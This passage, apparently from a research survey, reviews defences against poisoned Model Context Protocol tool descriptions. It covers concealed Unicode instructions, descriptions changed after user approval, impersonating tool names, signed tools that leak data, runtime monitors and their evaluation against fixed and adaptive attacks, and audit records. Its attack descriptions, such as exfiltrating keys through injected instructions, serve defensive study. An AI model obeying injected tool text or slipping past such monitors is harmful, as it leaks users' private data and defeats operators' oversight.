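Since detectors miss many poisoned descriptions, much of MCP's protection depends on a person's consent. A user typically approves a server when adding it to a client, and may also have to approve individual tool calls later. Approval protects the user only if the screen shows everything the model will read and that text doesn't change afterward, and MCP doesn't guarantee either condition.

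### Text missing from the approval screen

A client displays each tool description to the user and copies it into the model's context. Invisible characters in the description reach the model but don't appear on the screen. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) tested whether instructions hidden this way could get past a client's defences.

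Rashidi connected a working MCP client to a malicious server and tried eight ways of delivering instructions. The client had two simple defences. A keyword filter flagged text containing both a commanding phrase and a sensitive term such as "password". An approval view displayed the text without its invisible characters, to imitate what a user would see.

| Location of the malicious text | Reached the model's context | Flagged by the filter | Visible when displayed |
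|---|---|---|---|
| Description, in plain text (two techniques) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Description, in concealed characters | Yes | No | No |
| Input schema (two techniques) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tool name | Yes | No | Yes |
| Error message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Description changed after approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The filter caught four of the eight techniques, and a careful reader could have noticed three of the other four. Only the concealed text got past both defences. The last column may overstate what a reviewer would notice, because the error message and the changed description arrive after the user has approved the server, and the user sees them only if the client displays them then.

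Rashidi then repeated the test with three Python libraries for building MCP servers. All 32 outcomes, four for each technique, were the same with every library. This agreement is not surprising, because two of the libraries belong to MCP's official software kit and a server library mainly passes on whatever text the developer supplies. It shows that developers can't expect the library to clean up a description. The test provides less evidence about clients, because it used only one, and that client's approval view was a simulation of a commercial product's screen.

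Rashidi's test also checked only whether the concealed text reached the model, not whether the model obeyed it. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, invisible-character encoding never succeeded. The finding therefore concerns consent, since a user can read the whole approval screen carefully and still approve text that is not on it.

Rashidi proposes that clients either show a placeholder for every character they cannot display, as web browsers do, or reject the description. Signing the description would not solve this problem, because a signed description can also contain concealed characters.

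### Seven clients compared

Even ordinary text can escape notice if the client displays it badly. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven clients in November 2025 with four kinds of poisoned tool. The tools tried to make the agent read private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link or run a script from the internet. The researchers also rated whether each client checked descriptions before accepting them, and how fully it displayed a call's parameters, the values the agent is about to send to the tool.

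| Client | Checks descriptions | Visibility of parameters | Attacks prevented | Partly successful | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | No | Partial | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cursor | No | Low | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cline | Partly | High | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Continue | No | Partial | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Partly | Partial | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | No | Partial | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Langflow | No | Low | 1 | 3 | 0 |

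Five of the seven clients accepted descriptions without any check on their wording, and none scanned them systematically. Only Cline received the top grade for displaying parameters, and that grade seems lenient because Huang and colleagues report that users of Cline and Claude Desktop have to scroll sideways to read a long value in full. A user who clicked "Approve" without scrolling would not see a stolen password at the far end of the value. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, Cursor's confirmation window hid a stolen key in much the same way.

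The first column does not predict the results. Continue and Claude Code did not check descriptions, yet each prevented three of the four attacks. Huang and colleagues attribute much of this protection to refusals by the model. Most clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Cursor used its default selection of several models. The comparison therefore cannot separate the client's effect from the model's, although the researchers conclude that the choice of client matters more. The tested versions are also more than a year old, so the table is a poor guide to which client to install now.

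### Changes after approval

Even a complete and accurate screen shows the description at only one moment. The next time the client requests the tool list, the server can return a different description under the same name. Security researchers call this a "rug pull" when a provider first earns trust with a harmless version. The catalogue by Shen and colleagues includes a gradual form, in which small changes that each look unremarkable together turn a harmless tool into a malicious one.

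In Rashidi's test, the client approved a harmless file-listing tool, and the server returned a poisoned description when the client next requested the tool list. Nothing in the protocol made the client ask the user again. Rashidi reports that none of the eight techniques forced a new approval, but only this one changed a tool's description after approval, so the other seven don't show whether a change would force one. MCP lets a server notify the client that its tools have changed so that the client can fetch the new list, but the notification doesn't require the client to consult the user.

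The public registry offers little help in spotting such changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Of these, 8,900 had published more than one version, and 51.1% of that group had changed, between versions, the description, software packages or network addresses listed in the registry. The study also found that 370 had moved their remote service to a different host without changing their registry name. Many of these moves may have been innocent, such as a change of hosting company. But the registry does not record tool descriptions, so a user cannot look up last month's version of a tool's description there.

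### How pinning works

Pinning means storing a fingerprint of an approved description so that the client can detect any later change. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from the text, and changing even one character produces a different string. If the provider of the weather tool added a sentence about email to its description, the new fingerprint would not match the stored one, so the client would detect the change without having to interpret the sentence.

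Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) introduced a free program of this kind, mcp-context-protector. It relays messages between the client and the server, so it works with any MCP client. It stores the approved text itself, which serves the same purpose as a fingerprint.

1. When the client first connects to a server through the program, the program blocks the whole server. The agent cannot call the server's tools, and the model does not receive their descriptions.
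2. The user opens a separate command-line screen and reads the server's general instructions, its tool descriptions and its parameter descriptions.
3. If the user approves, the program saves this configuration in a file on the user's computer.
4. At each later connection, the program compares the server's current configuration with the saved one. It repeats the comparison whenever the server announces a change to its tools.
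5. If nothing has changed, the agent can use the server normally. If a tool is new, or its description or parameters have changed, the program withholds that tool until the user approves it. If the server's general instructions have changed, the program blocks the whole server.

Pinning software must withhold a changed description from the model. A warning would come too late if the model had already received the new text, because a poisoned description can do harm even if its tool is never called. The software must also compare every tool list that could reach the model with the approved version, because a dishonest server may not announce its changes.

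The comparison must ignore differences that do not matter. Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector* disregards the order of tools and parameters, according to its documentation, so a server that only reorders them does not trigger a review. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a check of 781 stored fingerprints of registry descriptions. The check wrongly reported 34 descriptions as changed because one program had removed surrounding spaces before calculating the fingerprint and the other had not.

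The program identifies a remote server by its web address and a local one by the command that starts it. If a client followed one of the 370 servers in Kraishan's census to its new host, the program would treat it as a new server and require a full review. But even a trivial change to a local server's start command also triggers a full review.

Mcp-context-protector also addresses one form of concealed text. Attackers can use terminal control sequences to hide text from someone reading in a command-line window. During a review, the program replaces the character that begins each sequence with the visible letters "ESC". The invisible characters in Rashidi's test are different and need the placeholder that Rashidi proposes. Without it, if a server added only invisible characters, pinning would detect a change, but the old and new descriptions would look identical to the reviewer.

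### What a signature adds

Pinning shows that a description has not changed, but not who wrote it. A cryptographic signature can identify the author. The publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

A tool's name does not establish who provides it. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) connected agents running five different models to a legitimate server and an attacker's server. They tested twelve combinations of name, description and input schema for the attacker's tool. The agents were most likely to go wrong when the attacker's tool had the same name as the legitimate one, a description that suited the task and a schema that accepted the same arguments. In those cases, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often called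 the attacker's tool, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked the user which tool to use. If the client had verified each provider's identity and tied the tool to it, the model would not have had to guess which tool was legitimate.

Signatures can also let a client accept updates without asking the user. The client stores a publisher's public key and accepts any new version signed with the matching secret key. This saves a great deal of reviewing, but it lets the publisher, or anyone who steals the secret key, change a description without the user's approval. A signed file can also include an expiry date. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a system that rejects unsigned, altered and expired requests to run a tool.

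The main obstacle to signing is adoption, since signing, unlike pinning, needs the provider's cooperation. Trail of Bits compares its program with the Extended Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a proposal to add signatures to MCP. ETDI could protect the whole ecosystem if widely adopted, but client and server developers would have to change their software and manage keys, which MCP does not currently require servers to do. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that servers publish signed documents about themselves. It acknowledges that public MCP servers do not yet do this, so for now its software relies on a document that the client's side signs locally.

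### Signed tools that leaked data

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* tested what happens when signed code is malicious. The researchers wrote 59 signed software releases, 52 of which contained hidden malicious code. Every release passed its signature check and performed its advertised function. The researchers then ran 51 attack cases three times each, with documents and credentials labelled to show who was allowed to receive them.

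When signature checks and a stored publisher key were the only defences, protected data reached an unauthorized destination in 114 of 153 runs (74.5%). The agent itself passed on the data in six of these runs, and the other 108 disclosures were attributable to the tools. One malicious tool read text from documents by sending them to an outside service it was allowed to use. It kept a confidential salary sheet from an earlier call and added it to the next permitted request, which should have contained only an invoice.

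The 74.5% shows that valid signatures did not prevent the leaks. It doesn't measure how often signed tools are malicious, because the researchers built the releases to leak. The "pinning" in this experiment applied to the publisher's key, not the tool's description. Pinning the description would not have revealed the hidden code either, because a provider can add such code without changing the description.

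### Malicious first versions and tired reviewers

Pinning preserves whatever description the user first approved. If that description was malicious, the program will accept it at every later connection and raise an alarm only if the provider removes the malicious text. Trail of Bits lets reviewers also scan descriptions with LlamaFirewall, Meta's collection of guard models and related checks. This may catch an obvious injection, but guard models have missed most of the poisoned descriptions in several published tests, so a reviewer should not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety.

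Pinning makes a thorough first review worthwhile. An organization can have a specialist read the description or compare it with the tool's code, as Song and colleagues do. The result remains valid for as long as the description and code stay the same, but without pinning, either could change unnoticed before the client next connects. For a local tool, the organization can store fingerprints of both, which it usually can't do for a remote server.

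The other objection is that honest providers update their tools often, and people who see too many harmless changes stop reading them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) followed 515 servers through an average of 18 versions each. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Edits to descriptions were among the most common changes.

Evidence from other approval prompts suggests that this fatigue is real. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. These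 findings concern prompts about an agent's actions, such as running a command. Reviews of changed descriptions should be rarer, but each requires more reading.

Clients have reduced requests to approve actions by confining the agent to a restricted environment and automatically approving what it does there. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cut such requests in Claude Code by 84%. This approach is hard to apply to tool descriptions, because a poisoned description can misdirect a trusted tool outside that environment.

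Trail of Bits acknowledges that alert fatigue could lead users to miss an attack or abandon the program. For servers that change often, it recommends that an organization's security engineers review updates centrally. Suppose 300 employees use a server that changes a description every week. Individual review would require 300 decisions a week, most of them by people with no security training, whereas central review would require one. The engineers could spend much longer on that decision, and would need to, because a mistake would affect all 300 employees.

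The burden may also fall on fewer servers than the figures from *MCPEvol-Bench* suggest. Bharti tracked the official registry for 89 days in 2026. Among servers observed often enough to judge, three-quarters of the entries never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Only 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. These descriptions were the registry's short summaries, which are limited to 100 characters. Longer tool descriptions may change more often.

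Bharti found that past changes are a poor guide to which servers need rechecking. Rechecking the 5% with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the previously observed servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its fingerprint changes, with occasional sweeps of the whole registry to cover new entries. Comparing fingerprints takes almost no computation, so a client can check every server and save the reviewer's time for those that have changed. For a local tool, the organization can also keep the approved version and review several updates together. If a remote provider offers only the latest version, the organization has to review each change promptly or do without the tool until it has.

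## Checks on the agent's actions while it runs

To do harm, a malicious description that gets past a scanner and a reviewer usually still has to make the agent call a tool it would not otherwise have called, put different data in an argument, or send the data to a different destination. A check on the agent's tool calls can stop such a call before it takes effect. The check doesn't need to find the malicious instruction, so it works the same way whether the instruction came from a description, a tool result or several fragments.

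The same action can be right for one task and wrong for another, as with the email in Invariant Labs' experiment. The check therefore has to compare actions with something, such as the user's request or the steps of a typical attack.

### One request through a runtime check

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, compare each action with rules derived from the user's request. In their worked example, a user asks an agent to summarize the three latest posts on a website and save the summary in a reports folder. Before the agent calls any tool, ClawGuard has the model turn the request into a short set of rules, which the user can edit and must confirm:

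- The agent may contact that website.
- It may use the reports folder.
- It may fetch pages and read and write files, but it may not run commands.

The operator's standing rules also apply, and the user cannot override them. For example, they forbid access to folders that hold passwords and keys.

The agent now proposes to fetch the first post. ClawGuard removes any secrets it recognizes from the arguments, then checks the tool and the web address against the rules. Both are allowed, so the call goes ahead, as do the calls for the other two posts. When the agent proposes to save the summary, ClawGuard checks the folder, which is also allowed. The user gets the summary without answering any further questions.

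In Zhao and colleagues' version, the third post also contains an injected instruction, and the model proposes a command that would send a private key to an outside server. ClawGuard blocks the command for two independent reasons: the task rules forbid commands, and the standing rules protect the folder that holds the key. It does not have to detect the injected instruction.

### Rules derived from the user's request

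For every call, ClawGuard extracts the tool or command, any file path and any network destination. It blocks the call if any of these is forbidden and allows it if all of them are permitted. Otherwise, it asks the user and blocks the call if no answer comes in time.

Deriving the rules before the first tool call protects them from poisoned tool results. Poisoned descriptions are harder to exclude because the agent receives them before it calls any tool. Zhao and colleagues specify that the model should derive the rules only from the user's stated objective, so an implementation has to keep tool descriptions out of this step.

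ClawGuard was tested with five models in OpenClaw, an agent framework, and compared with Task Shield, an earlier defence that checks whether each action contributes to the user's task. The table shows attack success rates on 438 scenarios from *MCPTox*.

| Model | No defence | Task Shield | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.4% | 34.7% | 16.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 39.5% | 20.3% | 13.0% |
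| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.1% | 23.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6% | 21.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 37.9% | 20.0% | 10.5% |

ClawGuard made much less difference on three benchmarks that place the attack in web pages, documents and similar content. The models already resisted at least 92.8% of those attacks without it.

In the security tests, the researchers automatically refused every call that needed a person's approval. This favours the defence, since a real user might approve a malicious call, but it also prevents agents from completing some legitimate tasks. On three benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents with ClawGuard kept an average of 87.4% of their original success rate when every approval was refused, and 95.1% when up to three approvals per task were allowed. The low attack success rates in the table therefore apply to the setting where agents kept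 87.4%. An operator who wants 95.1% has to rely on users to refuse malicious calls.

The loss was greatest on web tasks, where agents kept 78.5% of their success without approvals, compared with 94.9% on coding tasks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of pages in a web task, which leads to more calls that need approval. They measured lost tasks but not the share of harmless calls that ClawGuard stopped.

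The ClawGuard evaluation measured computing overhead in tokens, not seconds, and token use rose by about 5% on average. When a call needs the user's approval, waiting for the user will probably take longer than the extra computation.

The quality of the rules depends on the model that writes them, so an operator with a weak model gets less protection and a larger drop in task success. Without approvals, GPT-5.4 lost 8.1% of its original success on ordinary tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6%. In a further test with malicious or suspicious skills from a public repository, the weakest model resisted 41% of data theft attempts without ClawGuard and 67% with it.

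Some attacks succeed without any suspicious tool call. In the failures that Zhao and colleagues examined, malicious skills posed as company policy or style guides and biased a score or slanted a document. The agent used only the tools its task required, and the harm was in what it wrote. Zhao and colleagues count six such failures for GPT-5.4 and describe them as common to all five models, but their results table implies only five for GPT-5.4 and shows none for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

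All the benchmark attacks came from existing collections, so the results do not cover an attacker who takes ClawGuard's rules into account.

### A second model and fixed rules

*Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) combines three kinds of check. A signature on each tool description serves much the same purpose as pinning. A second language model is given the user's prompt, the agent's chosen tool and that tool's description, and classifies the call as safe or unsafe. A filter with fixed rules blocks recognizably risky patterns while the agent runs.

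The researchers simulated a company assistant with six tools for searching documents, sending mail, changing a calendar, reading files and running commands. They poisoned tool descriptions by adding a few plausible words that encouraged the agent to use more personal or company data than the task needed. GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5 then chose tools for a range of tasks. The table shows the main configurations and their average response times.

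| Defence | Unsafe calls | Harmless calls blocked | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 7% | 4.79 s |
| Signed descriptions | 29% | 9% | 5.12 s |
| Fixed rules at runtime | 27% | 14% | 5.51 s |
| Second model | 22% | 19% | 5.91 s |
| All three | 15% | 22% | 6.53 s |

The second model prevented the most unsafe calls but also blocked the most harmless ones. With all three checks, responses took 1.74 seconds longer, an increase of 36%.

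A false positive rate of 22% would make many agents hard to use. Each test task required only one choice of tool. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongly blocked call would reach 71% over five calls.

Jamshidi and colleagues report that task success fell from 93.5% to 78.4%. In every configuration, task success and the false positive rate add up to exactly 100%, so "success" seems to mean only that the defence let a harmless call through, not that the agent finished the job. The fall in task success therefore matches the rise in false positives and isn't separate evidence that the agent completed less work.

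Their false positive rates also vary within the paper. One table gives 28.2% for the second model alone but 21.8% for all three checks together. If each check can block a call, adding checks should not reduce false alarms, so the 19% for the second model in the table above is more plausible.

With all three checks in place, 18% of calls were still unsafe when the chosen tool's own description was poisoned, 11% when a malicious description affected how the model used other tools, and 15% when a description changed after approval. The 15% is surprisingly high for a defence that includes signed descriptions, and the paper does not explain it.

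The researchers also ran an automated search for prompts that made poisoned descriptions more effective. The share of these attacks that were blocked fell from 60% to 45% with GPT-5.3, from 49% to 37% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 42% to 30% with LLaMA-3.5. The starting rates match those of the models' baseline configuration, so this test apparently did not include the full defence. Jamshidi and colleagues leave tests with adaptive attackers to future work.

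### Suspicious sequences of calls

Some harmful results require several calls, each of which looks acceptable on its own. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a program that would sit between the client and its servers and look for sequences of calls typical of an attack.

ChainWatch would describe each call with 20 numbers covering the kind of action, the sensitivity of the arguments, the movement of data between calls and servers, the timing, and signs of tampering in the result. A hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from a series of observations, would then assign each call to one of six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other servers or agents) and exfiltration (sending data out).

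For calls with measurements *v₁* to *v_T*, such a model gives a series of stages *s₁* to *s_T* the probability

*P(s, v) = π(s₁) b(v₁ | s₁) × ∏ a(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) b(vₜ | sₜ)*,

where the product runs from the second call to the last. Here *π* is the probability of starting in a given stage, *a* is the probability of moving from one stage to the next, and *b* is the probability of seeing those measurements in that stage. The usual method picks the series of stages with the highest probability. A call that looks harmless by itself can therefore count as part of an attack because of the calls around it.

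Five rules would then check for suspicious sequences of actions. Two would block a call, for example when the agent reads data and then tries to send it over the network. The other three would only warn a person.

In one of the paper's attack scenarios, an agent with access to a bank account checks the balance, lists the payees, adds a new payee and transfers money. ChainWatch would issue a warning at the third call and block the fourth. But a user's request to pay a new supplier would lead to the same four calls. ChainWatch would monitor the messages between the client and servers but not the user's request, so it would have no direct way to distinguish the payment from the theft.

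Narayan and colleagues present a design rather than a working program, so how often this would happen is unknown. They traced five scenarios from the security literature through the design on paper, using measurements they chose themselves, and report no detection rates, false positive rates or delays. They warn that one rule, which reacts to sensitive data moving among several servers, could flag ordinary company work.

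The scenarios also show that the design needs more work. In one, only a warning rule applies, but the paper reports a critical alert, the level reserved for blocking rules. The model's probabilities are provisional because estimating them requires labelled records of whole sessions in which an attack builds up gradually, and the researchers found no benchmark that provides these. They also assume that attackers do not know ChainWatch's settings, so their work provides no evidence about attackers who do.

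### Measured results from ShieldMCP

*Securing the Tool Layer* (Yergattikar, 2026) reports measurements of ShieldMCP, a program whose checks include sequences of tool calls. ShieldMCP also relays messages between the agent and its servers. It examines tool descriptions before the agent plans, arguments before each call, and results before they reach the model. It tracks which data from one tool goes into later calls, and raises an alarm if a tool result leads to a call outside the agent's original plan.

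Yergattikar ran 487 attack cases three times on each of five models. The table compares attack success rates under ShieldMCP, a pattern filter, and a second model acting as judge.

| Attack | No defence | Pattern filter | Model as judge | ShieldMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned descriptions | 74.1% | 58.3% | 23.7% | 8.6% |
| Instructions in tool results | 47.2% | 41.1% | 18.4% | 5.8% |
| Chains of calls to several tools | 91.3% | 84.7% | 42.1% | 14.2% |

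The drop from 91.3% to 14.2% is evidence that tracking data between calls can help, although ShieldMCP did worse on longer chains. The comparison with the judge may be unfair for poisoned descriptions, because Yergattikar describes the judge as reading only tool results.

ShieldMCP lowered the completion rate on 200 ordinary tasks only slightly, from 98.5% to 96.8%, mainly because of unusually long descriptions and legitimate but unusual text in arguments. Three security engineers who reviewed a sample of alerts disagreed with the official labels mostly on descriptions that contained legitimate instructions.

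ShieldMCP's median delay was 118 milliseconds per call, and 95% of delays were 247 milliseconds or less. At the median, a task with 20 calls would take roughly 2.4 seconds longer. If the checks by Jamshidi and colleagues added 1.74 seconds to each call, they would add about 35 seconds to the same task. ShieldMCP's advantage could shrink in long sessions, because the work of comparing calls grows with the square of their number.

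These figures look better than those of Jamshidi and colleagues in every respect, but the two tests used different attacks and models. The models Yergattikar tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old. The published rates combine all of ShieldMCP's checks, so they do not show how much of the protection against poisoned descriptions came from reading the descriptions in advance and how much from checking calls. Yergattikar acknowledges that an attacker who knows the defence could adapt to it.

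### Detectors that read the model's attention

None of these checks can directly show why the model chose a call. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to trace the reason through attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier parts of its context as it produces each new token. If a call to an email tool depended heavily on the description of an unrelated tool, that description may have caused the call.

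MindGuard measures the attention that a proposed call pays to the user's request and to each tool's description. It first removes tokens that attract attention whatever the task, then adds up the squares of the remaining attention weights, so that many tiny weights do not amount to much. For every tool the agent is not calling, it computes

*anomaly ratio = attention to that tool ÷ (attention to the user's request + attention to the called tool)*.

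Suppose the unrelated tool scores 0.45, the user's request 0.20 and the called tool 0.30. The ratio is 0.45/(0.20 + 0.30), or 0.9. If this is above the operator's threshold, MindGuard raises an alarm and identifies the unrelated tool as the source. It calculates this separately for the choice of tool and for the arguments, so it can also detect a changed recipient in an otherwise correct call.

Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on calls from *MCPTox* and on calls from another collection with no poisoned descriptions. These are the results for Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode:

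| Threshold | Hijacked calls caught | Normal calls flagged, poisoned description present | Normal calls flagged, no poisoned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

At the highest threshold, MindGuard caught 62 of 68 hijacked calls and raised no false alarms on 479 calls without poisoned descriptions. It added less than a second, under 5% of the response time, and needed no extra tokens because it reuses attention weights the model has already computed.

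The method requires access to the model's internals, so only the model's provider or an organization that runs an open-weight model itself can use it. The tested models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

MindGuard assumes that only the user's request and the called tool's own description should influence a call. Honest descriptions, such as Google Cloud's for `execute_sql`, sometimes influence calls to other tools, so MindGuard's low false positive rates may not hold for servers whose tools refer to one another.

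MindGuard does not cover calls to the poisoned tool itself, because Wang and colleagues expect ordinary permission checks to stop them. This leaves out a large share of attacks. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, about half of the successful runs involved a call to a tool on the malicious server.

Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it hard to change a tool call without drawing the model's attention, but they did not test any attacks designed to do this. They acknowledge that attention does not strictly show what caused a decision, and that their argument is not a proof.

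### Restricting tools after the agent reads untrusted text

The lack of adaptive testing matters because testing against fixed attacks has made other defences look much stronger than they were. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Dongol instead proposes restricting what the agent can do and proving what the restriction prevents.

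The proofs concern agents in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed series of steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. The language model helps carry out those steps, and a monitor allows or denies every tool call.

Suppose Alice asks such an agent to summarize an email. The agent has her account number in memory and can fetch web pages. If the email contains an instruction to send the account number to a website, the model may follow it. Dongol's remedy is a "fence", in which the monitor withdraws the web tool when the agent reads the email and does not give it back. The model may still attempt the call, but the monitor denies it. Alice still gets her summary because the plan does not use the web.

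A precise definition of a leak has to allow for information the agent is supposed to disclose. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker who can use it to distinguish two possible values of a secret could also distinguish them using the reference agent, perhaps with a different message. If Alice's agent sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar adds no leak by this definition, but one that obtains a password reset code does, because no meeting request would have revealed the code.

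Dongol proved that the fence makes every plan relatively secure if, by the first untrusted read, the monitor has withdrawn every tool an injection could call. The proof, checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, covers all injected text that makes the model issue single calls at times fixed in advance. It assumes that every call passes through the monitor and that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing. Within these limits, the guarantee holds against attackers who know the defence, something no set of test attacks can establish.

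The monitor can stop an agent from completing its task. For example, an agent that has to reply after reading an email cannot do so if the monitor has withdrawn its email tool. This loss does not affect whether the agent meets the definition of security, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the tool too. A monitor that denied every call would be perfectly secure under this definition, so an operator has to measure task completion separately. Dongol gives proofs and small examples but does not measure delay or completed tasks.

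Approval can restore some of this ability. Dongol recommends that the user approve the exact call, including its arguments, instead of giving general permission to use a tool. In a modelled email agent, this ensured that only approved replies went out, whereas general permission let an injected call send private data. Another recommendation is to give tools back only in a new session, when the untrusted text is no longer in the model's context.

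Dongol excludes tool poisoning and agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, both of which are common with MCP. Simply extending the fence to poisoned descriptions would not work well, because the monitor would have to withdraw the tools before the task began.

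## Recording the full context and what an audit costs

A runtime check can stop a harmful call without showing why the model proposed it. To find and remove the text responsible, an investigator needs a full record of the agent's context, because a log of its calls doesn't show what the model had read. Researchers who test attacks and detectors need such records too, and in one case the records overturned the researchers' own main result.

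### The contents of a full record

Suppose an agent has the weather tool, a tool for reading notes and a tool for sending email, and it emails a private note to an unfamiliar address. A full record of the session would contain the following:

| Item | In this example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the model | All the text the host sent before the model proposed the email, in order | What the model could have read |
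| Descriptions in force | The descriptions and schemas of all three tools at that moment | Whether one had changed or contained an instruction |
| Tool results | The forecast and the note | Whether the instruction came from a result, and which private data the model had |
| Model output | The proposed email, as the model wrote it | What the model attempted |
| Executed call | The email the software sent, with the server's reply | What actually happened |
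| Authorization | The user's request and any approvals | Whether the user wanted this email |
| Fingerprints | A hash of each item above | Whether anyone has altered an item, and which items belong together |

The fingerprints can also show where data went. Ahmed and Abbas stored a hash of each protected note an agent read and of each message it sent. A match between the two meant that the agent had sent the note's exact text. The method misses summaries and slightly altered copies of a note, because their hashes would not match.

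The host is the best place to make the record because it assembles the request. An outside scanner often can't see the tool descriptions. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 remote servers and reached 76, of which 63 (82.9%) required credentials to list their tools. Most of the 63 were on one hosting platform, so the share may differ elsewhere. A client with credentials receives the descriptions anyway and can save them.

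Even the host may not have the model's exact input. Ahmed and Abbas ran open-weight models and could record the final text, including the formatting each model requires. With a commercial model, the provider may assemble the final prompt itself, as Anthropic does when it builds a system prompt from the tool definitions. The operator can then record what it sent, but not the finished prompt.

### What a log of calls cannot answer

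A log of calls lists the tools the agent used, their arguments and usually their results. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, such a log would show an ordinary call to a trusted email tool with an unfamiliar recipient. The log would look the same if the user had asked for that recipient. The false rule that caused the call was in the description of an addition tool. The agent never called that tool, so it would not appear in the log.

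The absence of a malicious call is just as ambiguous. Shaikh and Montaruli counted the 250 Pydantic AI runs that stopped at registration as resistant. In another scenario, Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosted the models, rejected the malicious tool's name from seven of the frameworks because of the characters it contained. Neither case tested whether the model would resist. Several frameworks also replaced tool names with hashes in their transcripts, so Shaikh and Montaruli had to combine the transcripts with the malicious server's log to avoid undercounting attacks.

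A server's log may not match what the model reads, because the framework can change a result in between. *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026) cites one bug report that LangChain's MCP software ignored the structured part of tool results, and another that Microsoft's Agent Framework passed on the output twice when a server supplied it in two formats.

Clients also differ in which descriptions they load. In *What do your attached MCP servers actually cost you in tokens*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, the company says its editor first gives the model only a short catalogue of servers and tool names, and loads a full description when the agent needs it. Yet PolicyLayer, a software vendor, lists Cursor among the clients that load every definition at the start. The two accounts may describe different versions. The difference matters to an investigator because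 a poisoned description that the client never loaded can't have influenced the model. Only the saved requests would show which descriptions were loaded in a particular session.

### How one experiment's records overturned its result

Ahmed and Abbas originally planned to measure attacks and had not set out to audit an experiment. They gave four small open-weight models simulated tools that returned fixed weather, inventory or internal-note data, and an outbox that stored messages without sending them. They used three versions of the text describing the tools. One was clean, one had tool descriptions containing an instruction to forward data, and one had a similar instruction in a general summary of what the tools could do. At first the results looked clear, because attacks succeeded only with the poisoned versions.

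The experiment comprised 10,200 runs, but the saved requests contained only 180 distinct combinations of request and model. The 15 tasks, each with three versions of the tool text, made 45 different requests, and each request went to four models. Some combinations ran 11 times and others 162 times, but the output never differed between repeats because the researchers had set the models to choose the most probable token every time.

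This repetition can make a result look much more certain than it is. The margin of error of a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations. An analyst who treated the 10,200 runs as independent, rather than the 180 requests, would report a margin about 7.5 times too small, since √(10,200/180) ≈ 7.5. Even 180 overstates the number of independent observations, because those requests share 15 tasks.

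The records also showed that part of the planned experiment never happened. Ahmed and Abbas had intended to include attack texts from AgentDojo and two other collections, and their ledger had 234 entries for them. But the fields for the texts' fingerprints were empty, and the program had set the retrieved content to "none" in every run, so only the two short forwarding instructions reached the models. The defences they had planned to compare were also missing. Runs labelled with different defences had identical prompts and outputs.

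The most serious fault was in the grading. The program flagged each run that contained poisoned text, and only flagged runs could count as attacks. It graded a flagged run as "attack success" if the agent had used at least two tools, even if the user had authorized both, and many of the tasks required two.

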